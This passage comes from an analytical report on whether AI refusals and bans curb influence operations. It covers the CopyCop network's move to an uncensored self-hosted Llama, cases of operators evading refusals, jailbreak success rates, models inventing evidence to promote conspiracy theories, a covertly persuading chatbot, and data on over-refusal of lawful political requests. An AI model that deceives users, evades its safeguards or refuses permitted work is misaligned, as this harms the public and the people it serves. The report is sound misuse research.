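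Most of the articles were real news stories that a language model had rewritten with a political slant. The operators revealed this when they published some of their instructions to the model. More than 90 articles on one site included a request to rewrite the story from a conservative position hostile to the French government. Recorded Future judged that the model was very likely made by OpenAI.

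Most of the stories that attracted attention came from a smaller number of false stories written by people, including a claim that Ukraine's president had bought a former home of King Charles for £20 million. One post about it got more than 250,000 views in a day. Removing the language model would not have removed these stories, although the sites carrying them would have had fewer other articles.

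### DC Weekly before and after AI

Wack and colleagues found that DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day after it began using AI. They had an almost complete record of the site because they downloaded its posts before the BBC exposed the operation, and they analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. They concluded that the site switched from copying articles to rewriting them with AI on 20 September. From that day the wording was new, although many stories still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as articles elsewhere. One DC Weekly story carried a note saying that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

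The researchers compared the AI period with the site's busier months because the site had slowed down a lot in the two months before the change, and using those two months as the baseline would have exaggerated the increase. But the slowdown may also mean the operators were already reorganising for other reasons.

To test whether the extra articles were less convincing, the team randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Participants rated how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the site. Articles from both periods increased agreement. The older ones did so slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the site about equally credible in both periods (p = 0.51). The older articles came from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and RT, so the model's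 articles were roughly as persuasive as those of professional partisan writers.

Wack and colleagues also report that the site's topics became more diverse, with an index of diversity rising from 0.29 to 0.45. The index averages the mix of topics within each article, so it is a poor measure of the range of subjects across the site. A site with one article purely about crime and another purely about football would score zero. Better evidence of a wider range is that the operators began taking stories from Fox News and Russian state media, which they could now translate or slant automatically.

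If DC Weekly's operators lost access to AI, the site's output would fall back to its earlier level only if they returned to copying and pasting. When the network had trouble with Western AI systems in 2024, it got its own model.

### The switch to a self-hosted model

The most detailed account of the switch is a Washington Post investigation from October 2024, reprinted in the Sun Journal, that draws on more than 150 documents a European intelligence service obtained. According to the documents, John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who fled to Moscow, ran the sites with money from an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Some of the payments came after the sites began having trouble accessing Western AI systems in spring 2024. Dougan asked for a server that could generate its own AI content, and a new server was working by the summer. He denies running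 the sites and says the documents must be fabrications.

This is the best evidence that a restriction caused an influence operation to switch models. It is incomplete because the article doesn't say whether OpenAI had banned Dougan's accounts, its models had refused his requests, or the difficulty was something else.

Dougan also had other reasons to want a server. One of his web domains had been blocked that spring, and he had to find a new one for DC Weekly. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere* describes the server as a way to avoid foreign web hosts that would block the operation, and doesn't mention AI companies cutting the operation off. In January 2025, Dougan complained publicly that Western models were too biased to promote Russian news. So he might have built the server even if no AI provider had acted against him.

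The network doesn't seem to have lost its audience. NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, put its views at 37.7 million in May 2024 and 64 million by October. These figures appear to be running totals since September 2023, although the Post describes the increase as dramatic growth. If so, the network got roughly 4.7 million views a month up to May and 5.3 million a month afterwards, a rise that the approaching US election could easily explain. Retained exposure for this one operation was therefore probably about 100% or a little higher, though a military intelligence service paid for the replacement.

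Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reported in September 2025 that the network had created more than 300 sites that year. It was also likely using versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, without the usual safeguards. The company inferred this from several clues:

- One article included a remark by the model that its knowledge ended in January 2023, close to the March 2023 date for a Llama model.
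- A website tied to Dougan had a login page for software that people use to chat with self-hosted models.
- In a French television interview, Dougan showed code that called a program for running models locally.
- At a meeting in Moscow, he mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama.

Together, these clues make a self-hosted Llama model very likely. The evidence for the exact version is weaker, since Recorded Future named two candidates for being the most popular of their kind.

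It also suggests that the weaker model made the operators more careless. Some articles contained output saying that the model hadn't understood the request. But CopyCop had published the same sort of mistake in 2024, when it was probably using OpenAI's models, so these errors are weak evidence that switching models harmed the operation.

The number of sites is a poor measure of the network's reach. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried stories invented by CopyCop or been mentioned on social media. The others just republished rewritten news.

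Recorded Future sells subscriptions to a threat-tracking service, and both reports advise readers to use its products against CopyCop. This gives the company a commercial reason to make the network seem important, but researchers at Clemson University, Microsoft and a French government agency have broadly supported its account of who runs the network and why.

### Returning operators and second models

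AI providers know more than outside researchers about what operators ask for, because they can read the requests. They have been publishing cases since 2024. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes a commercial operation that used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts for its clients. These accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones.

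The table lists five later cases in which an operator returned, used several accounts or had another way to do the work. The cases come from OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Operation | Reported by | Sign of returning or using other tools |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop News", run from Russia | OpenAI | Came back after OpenAI exposed it in 2024, and made videos with other companies' AI |
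| "No Bell", pro-Russian articles in Africa | OpenAI | Also used Google's Gemini for images |
| Chinese campaign against a Japanese politician | OpenAI | Went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Anthropic | One person rotated through 29 Claude accounts and probably took image requests to another model |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Anthropic | Anthropic found it through a tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender |

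The Chinese campaign is the clearest example of a refusal that didn't stop an operation. In mid-October 2025, someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was evidently the same campaign. The report followed most of the original plan, and OpenAI found one of its hashtags spreading in small numbers on X and other sites.

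We don't know what the operators used instead of ChatGPT. The user's other reports described a programme with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese open-weight models running on its own computers. The user had also drafted the plan before asking for help, so people could have finished it without AI. An operation with fewer staff might have found the refusal harder to get around.

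Refusals sometimes changed what an operator asked for. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user switched to stories based on anonymous sources. The operators of a Malaysian election platform reworded their requests in milder terms after Claude refused to write a defamatory document. Anthropic doesn't say whether either operation got the refused content elsewhere. If they didn't, the refusals may have protected some named people even though both operations continued.

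The Kenyan case shows that AI companies can make it harder for banned operators to switch providers by sharing information. An operator banned by OpenAI can open an account with Anthropic in minutes, but Anthropic may close it quickly if OpenAI shares what it knows. This works only between companies that can see what their users are doing, so it would not have caught Dougan, who ran a model on his own server.

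It can also be hard to tell whether an operator has returned. OpenAI found an X account in one Chinese network posting images that accounts from an earlier operation had shared, but decided that this was not enough to prove a connection.

### How large the audiences were

OpenAI's case "Fish Food" illustrates why banning an AI account may have little effect on how many people see its output. The banned ChatGPT accounts were linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. Users of these accounts wrote posts for Rybar and for seemingly unrelated accounts on X and Telegram.

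In one case, a single request produced seven posts, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most popular post came from an account with over 600,000 followers and got more than 150,000 views. The least popular came from an account with 827 followers and got 57 views. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI.

The conclusion is plausible, though it rests on only six posts. The larger account got about one view for every four followers and the smaller one about one for every 15, so the gap in views was even wider than the gap in followers. Banning the ChatGPT accounts didn't remove any of those followers. If the operators wrote their next posts by hand or with another model, the audience ratio would be about one. OpenAI doesn't report whether the X accounts posted less after the ban, so the effect on output is unclear. Some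 of the X accounts had already been posting material that didn't come from OpenAI's models.

Most operations in the providers' reports had much smaller audiences. Anthropic writes that the nine it describes mostly drew little or no genuine engagement. The operations with the widest reach supplied radio stations, television channels or state news agencies, which already had audiences.

Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for content confined to a single community on one platform, to six. It measures where content has spread rather than how many people saw it. OpenAI gave Fish Food a three despite Rybar's large following. It gave No Bell a low four because African news websites had published some of its articles, even though its most popular Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers.

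Some operations may have reached few people because AI providers caught them early. Anthropic can sometimes see an operation while its operators are still planning it, before a social media company has anything to remove. But early bans can't explain every failure. A French advertising agency used Claude to run about 70 fake news sites, which it registered in mid-2025. Anthropic's report covers only operations it disrupted from that December onwards, so the disruption came months after the sites were registered. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most attracted little visible attention. This supports the view that distribution is harder than production, at least for operators who start without an audience.

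The same problem appears in a case from August 2026. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company banned accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, the supposed Israeli think tank whose operators had used VPNs to reach ChatGPT. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that posts from individual accounts got few views, while some Telegram channels had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. The institute's website stayed online after the ban. OpenAI had checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were real academic work under the wrong author's name, which can be produced without a language model.

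### Operators who leave no trace

We can't estimate from these reports what share of operators give up when they lose an AI system. Suppose that providers ban 100 operators. Eighty stop, 15 move to another hosted model where investigators later notice them, and five set up their own open-weight model, where providers can't see them. Published cases would describe some of the 15 and give the impression that bans rarely work, even though most of the operators had stopped. If only five had stopped and 80 had moved to their own models, the providers would see the same thing. We know about CopyCop's switch largely because someone obtained its documents.

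The providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it picked notable and novel examples rather than typical ones. Each company has reason to present itself as vigilant and the operations as failures. Outsiders usually can't read the requests to verify these accounts, but they can check some of what appears in public. For instance, when Quiroz-Gutierrez contacted a professor whom the Burke Institute listed as an expert, the professor said she had no connection with it. The institute denies that it is a front.

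Case reports are therefore most useful for showing what is possible. CopyCop shows that a well-funded operation can replace a hosted model and keep its audience, and the Takaichi campaign shows that an operation can proceed after a refusal. Neither case shows what share of operators in general switch to another model, and small operators with little money are the most likely to stop unnoticed.

### Lawful political campaigns

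Groups that operate lawfully and openly also use AI to make political content. Kapoor and Narayanan found that candidates and their supporters who used it in the 2024 elections mostly seemed to want better material rather than to mislead anyone. An invented shot of a busy factory in a campaign ad probably misleads hardly anyone, but attributing words to a candidate who never spoke them could mislead many people.

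Such campaigns have little in common with the accounts Twitter banned in January 2021. Those users had broken Twitter's rules, and they lost their followers along with their accounts. A campaign that an AI provider turns away still has its advertising budget and its supporters. It can hire an agency that uses a different model, or pay an actor and an editor. If it spends most of its money promoting its ads, even a large increase in the cost of making them may matter little.

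Banning the most active users would also be much harder to justify for political campaigns than for covert propagandists, against whom it looks efficient. An AI provider that refused all political advertising would disadvantage a party that relied on AI more than its opponents, even if it applied the rule equally. A broadcaster or social media company that rejected only deceptive ads would be closer to what Twitter did, because it would take away the ads' audience.

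## Controlled tests of refusals and substitute AI systems

Researchers can send identical requests to several AI systems to test how often a user refused by one could get the same work from another, which case reports can't show. They can also compare a chatbot's accuracy with that of the sources people might try if it declined to answer.

### The same request to several systems

The clearest comparison comes from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In one of their four experiments, 1,272 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with one of four leading models and rated their belief again. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to invent evidence, but left its normal safeguards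 in place. They used an AI judge to check, from the start of each conversation, whether the model was arguing its assigned side.

These are the results when the researchers told the model to promote the theory:

| Model | Conversations in which it complied | False share of its claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
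| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in 15.6%. The other three models mostly complied, and people who talked to them came away believing the theory much more. (All the participants started out undecided, so firm sceptics may be harder to move.)

When systems differ this much, a strict system's refusals prevent misleading content only if people give up after being refused. Suppose 100 people ask GPT-5.2 to argue for a conspiracy theory, and about 21 succeed. If the other 79 give up, the refusals have stopped all their requests. If half of them try Grok, which complies 94% of the time, another 37 succeed, for a total of 58. If all of them try Grok, the total is 95, and the refusals have prevented almost nothing. The test didn't measure how many people would switch,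 because the researchers chose the systems and no refused user had to decide what to do next.

*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) asked four models to help someone dodge a claim, for example by attacking the person who made it or changing the subject. The test combined 80 claims with 15 ways of wording the request and produced 23,990 responses, which two AI judges scored. GPT-5.5 refused 52.8% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 47.3%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 refused less than 1% of the time. These debating tricks are legal and don't always involve a falsehood, so this is a less direct test of misinformation.

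The wording of a request affected refusals much more than the claim did. If the user mentioned running a political campaign and asked for a particular trick, GPT-5.5 refused every time and Claude 85% of the time. If the request was for a debate coach's examples for students, no model refused more than 0.6% of the time. The models nearly always named the trick in those answers, but a user could delete the label. Whether the claim was true also made little difference. The four models together refused 27.1% of requests to deflect from true claims and 25.5% of requests to deflect from false ones, although a safeguard against misinformation should presumably block the first kind more often.

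GPT-5.5 and Claude tended to refuse the same requests, but someone refused by both would need only one permissive system, and Kanke's test included two.

A system can refuse many requests for one task and few or none for another, so a single refusal rate for "misinformation" would hide the difference. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) reports a test in which ten models were asked to write posts supporting made-up claims. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 of 540 requests and Claude Opus 5 refused three. The other eight models refused none, including GPT-5.5, which declined more than half of Kanke's requests for debating tricks.

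Image generators' safeguards have also varied in how often they fail. The newspaper Dawn reported on a 2024 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which Midjourney's safeguards failed in 40% of cases and ChatGPT's in about 3%. Providers have since changed their systems, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI’s Sora*, found that Sora 2 made realistic videos for 16 of 20 false claims. They tested no other system, so their results don't show whether a user refused by Sora 2 could have succeeded with another.

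### Getting past a refusal

Some users can get around a refusal without switching to another AI system. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, on politically sensitive requests that models had first refused. In English, jailbreaks succeeded on 64% of the requests GPT-5.5 had refused but only 8% of those Claude Opus 4.7 had refused. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't show how hard a system's refusals are to get around.

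Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards, but they may not need to. Six of the ten models in the test with made-up claims were open-weight, and none of them refused anything. Costello and colleagues also compared the ordinary version of an older hosted model, GPT-4o, with a version whose safeguards had been almost entirely removed. Both versions tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations. CopyCop probably used open-weight models without their usual safeguards, but it may have gained little from removing the safeguards if it only wanted slanted news articles.

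### How persuasive a substitute is

A substitute that complies might still be less persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* measured the persuasiveness of 19 models by having 76,977 people in the UK each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of them. Larger models were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added only about 1.6 percentage points to its effect on opinion. Later training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by about 3 points.

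Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, moved opinion by about 6 points without special training for persuasion. It reached about 9 points when the researchers had it draft at least 12 versions of each reply and used a second model to choose the most persuasive one. The older version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.6 points and the newer one by 11.8.

To reproduce this result, a propagandist whom OpenAI had banned would also need to build a replacement for the model that chose the replies, which was a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations. Without that model, the small model still had roughly 70% of the older GPT-4o's persuasive effect. Telling models to use lots of facts and evidence was an easier way to make them more persuasive. This instruction made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade, but it also made their claims less accurate.

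*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading hosted models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that Claude was the most persuasive and Grok the least. Someone who switched from Claude to Grok might therefore lose some persuasive power, although the two had similar effects when they promoted conspiracy theories.

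Hackenburg and colleagues found in their 2026 experiments that the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect on opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether participants thought the persuader had made things up (r = 0.05). A substitute AI system that makes more mistakes may therefore be just as useful to a propagandist.

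### Persuasion outside an experiment

Most of these effects were measured immediately after conversations that researchers had arranged. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. It was still detectable, while the effect of the human persuaders was not.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested conditions closer to everyday use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One version covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others were ordinary chatbots, and some of their users had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single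 open conversation moved it by 21.

The difference probably comes more from exposure than from secrecy. The covert chatbot depended on people mentioning economic policy, which most probably don't discuss with a chatbot very often. In the open conversation, the researchers made sure everyone spent time on it. A propagandist can't do that, and few people responded when Chen and colleagues used ads to invite strangers to chat.

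People who change their minds may not spread the idea further. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation and rate how likely they were to share it. After talking to a Claude or Grok model that promoted the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it rose by about 9 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. When the four models argued against the theory, the proportion fell by 24 points. The posts were exercises, so nobody knows how many of them participants would have published or how many people would have read them.

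Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong effects seen in experiments have not appeared in the real world. The results of the eight-week study fit this claim, but a successful covert campaign would be hard to detect.

### False answers and declined questions

NewsGuard regularly tests chatbots with false claims that are circulating in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares the results for ten leading systems in August 2024 and August 2025. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the other two rows, and should consist mostly of answers that corrected the claim.

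| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Other answers | 51% | 65% |

NewsGuard calls this a structural trade-off, because chatbots stopped declining questions as they began to search the web. Its headline covers only the increase in false answers, but good answers increased too. For every 100 prompts, the chatbots declined 31 fewer and gave 17 more false answers and 14 more good ones. Among the prompts they answered, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, as one would expect if they had previously declined many of the questions they were likely to get wrong.

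The trade-off doesn't explain every system's results. According to the technology site The Decoder, Perplexity corrected all the false claims in August 2024 but repeated almost half of those tested a year later. Greater willingness to answer can't be the reason, because it hadn't declined anything in 2024. It may have found worse sources in 2025, or the second set of claims may have been harder. Claude repeated 10% of the false claims in 2025, which shows that a chatbot can answer nearly every question without repeating a third of the false claims.

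NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at just over 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026. The test used only ten false claims and a different set of chatbots, so the drop from 35% is weak evidence of improvement.

Chatbots can also decline more selectively. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that the GPT-5.4 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to decline factual questions more often when the answer was harder to produce, while two smaller Gemini models never declined. If a chatbot declines mainly the questions it is likely to get wrong, it can avoid many errors while withholding few correct answers.

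### What happens after a chatbot declines

If a chatbot won't answer, the user may try a search engine. NPR and NewsGuard compared the two in July 2026 (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR, 2026). They asked six chatbots and four search engines two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. One question was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

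The chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time. They left it unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries that appear above search results left it unchallenged most often. If a chatbot refuses to answer, the user could therefore easily get a worse answer from a search engine.

The comparison may even have favored search engines, because NPR counted a page of results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the false story. If nine links repeated it and one corrected it, the search engine passed, even though many people would click on one of the nine. However, the test included only 30 questions, and Google objected that people rarely ask questions like these.

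*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, tested AI models on questions about voting in US elections. GPT-5.5 gave accurate, specific and complete answers 89% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 84% and Meta's Muse Spark 61%. Across all the models, 12% of answers could have seriously misled a voter. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for election day.

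If GPT-5.5 declined every question about voting and more than about 28% of its users asked Muse Spark instead, more people would get a flawed answer than before. The threshold would be about 69% if they asked Gemini instead. Many of these flaws were omissions, such as a missing deadline, so the calculation overstates the number of false answers.

Other tests produce much higher error rates. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a Forum AI study found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the election answers from four chatbots. A long answer about a candidate's record has more room for a small mistake than an answer about a registration deadline, so an error rate from one test shouldn't be compared with a substitute's error rate from another.

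Publishing better information can help regardless of which AI system people use. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found that several models repeated false claims about recent events but gave corrected answers after it published fact checks on some of those claims. This suggests that a temporary refusal might be most useful in the first hours of a news story, before chatbots can find reliable information.

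### Refusing legitimate requests

Over-refusal, which means declining harmless or useful requests, has become rare for ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of these questions across nine languages and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44% overall but 2% in Zulu, so speakers of some languages got worse service.

*That Violates My Policies* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 64 legal but controversial political requests each, 24 for abstract arguments and 40 for Facebook posts. Results in brackets are for the same company's earlier model, where the researchers had tested one in February 2024.

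| Model | Arguments written | Facebook posts written | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% (70%) | 85% (33%) | 91% (46%) |
| GPT-5 | 100% (100%) | 68% (56%) | 80% (71%) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% (100%) | 58% (0%) | 73% (36%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 75% | 40% | 53% |

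Most of the models were less likely to write a post than to make the same kind of argument in the abstract. This makes some sense as a safeguard against using them to produce propaganda, because a post is ready to publish. But people with unpopular opinions also write posts, and a propagandist can turn an abstract argument into a post in a minute or two. The researchers submitted each request only once, in English, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

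Counting refusals can also miss cases where a model writes the opposite of what it was asked to write. In another chapter of the same report, Greene and Shapiro found no outright refusals when they asked four models to take sides on questions drawn from news headlines. But when they asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek for posts answering "no", the models wrote posts answering "yes" 22% of the time.

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues argue that international human rights law should guide companies. Under that law, restrictions on speech must be clear, necessary and proportionate, and they consider most rules on misinformation too vague to meet that standard. Vague rules are particularly worrying when a government has an interest in what a model refuses. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* found that DeepSeek refused 90% of the study's politically sensitive requests about China and 11% of those about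 other countries. The pattern extends beyond Chinese companies. The Oversight Board (2026) found that models refused to produce political material more often when the request mentioned a country with tighter limits on speech. People in those countries may most need help with such material.

The case for broader refusal is that people are bad at judging what AI systems tell them. If they can't tell when a chatbot is inventing evidence, they can't protect themselves, and Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy these systems. Refusing is also a small burden on the provider and may stop casual users who wouldn't bother to look elsewhere. This argument is strongest for plainly deceptive requests, such as a fake news report about a closed polling station, and much weaker for requests for one-sided political opinions, because the harm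 is harder to identify and more of the people asking have legitimate reasons.

When people are seeking information, correcting a false claim is often better than refusing to answer. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds compared with the version that had almost no safeguards, while its ability to argue against them barely changed. GPT-5.2 usually corrected the theory without any such instruction, and people who talked to it believed the theory less afterward. A refusal would have left their beliefs unchanged. Correction does much less against a propagandist, who can discard the answer and ask another system.
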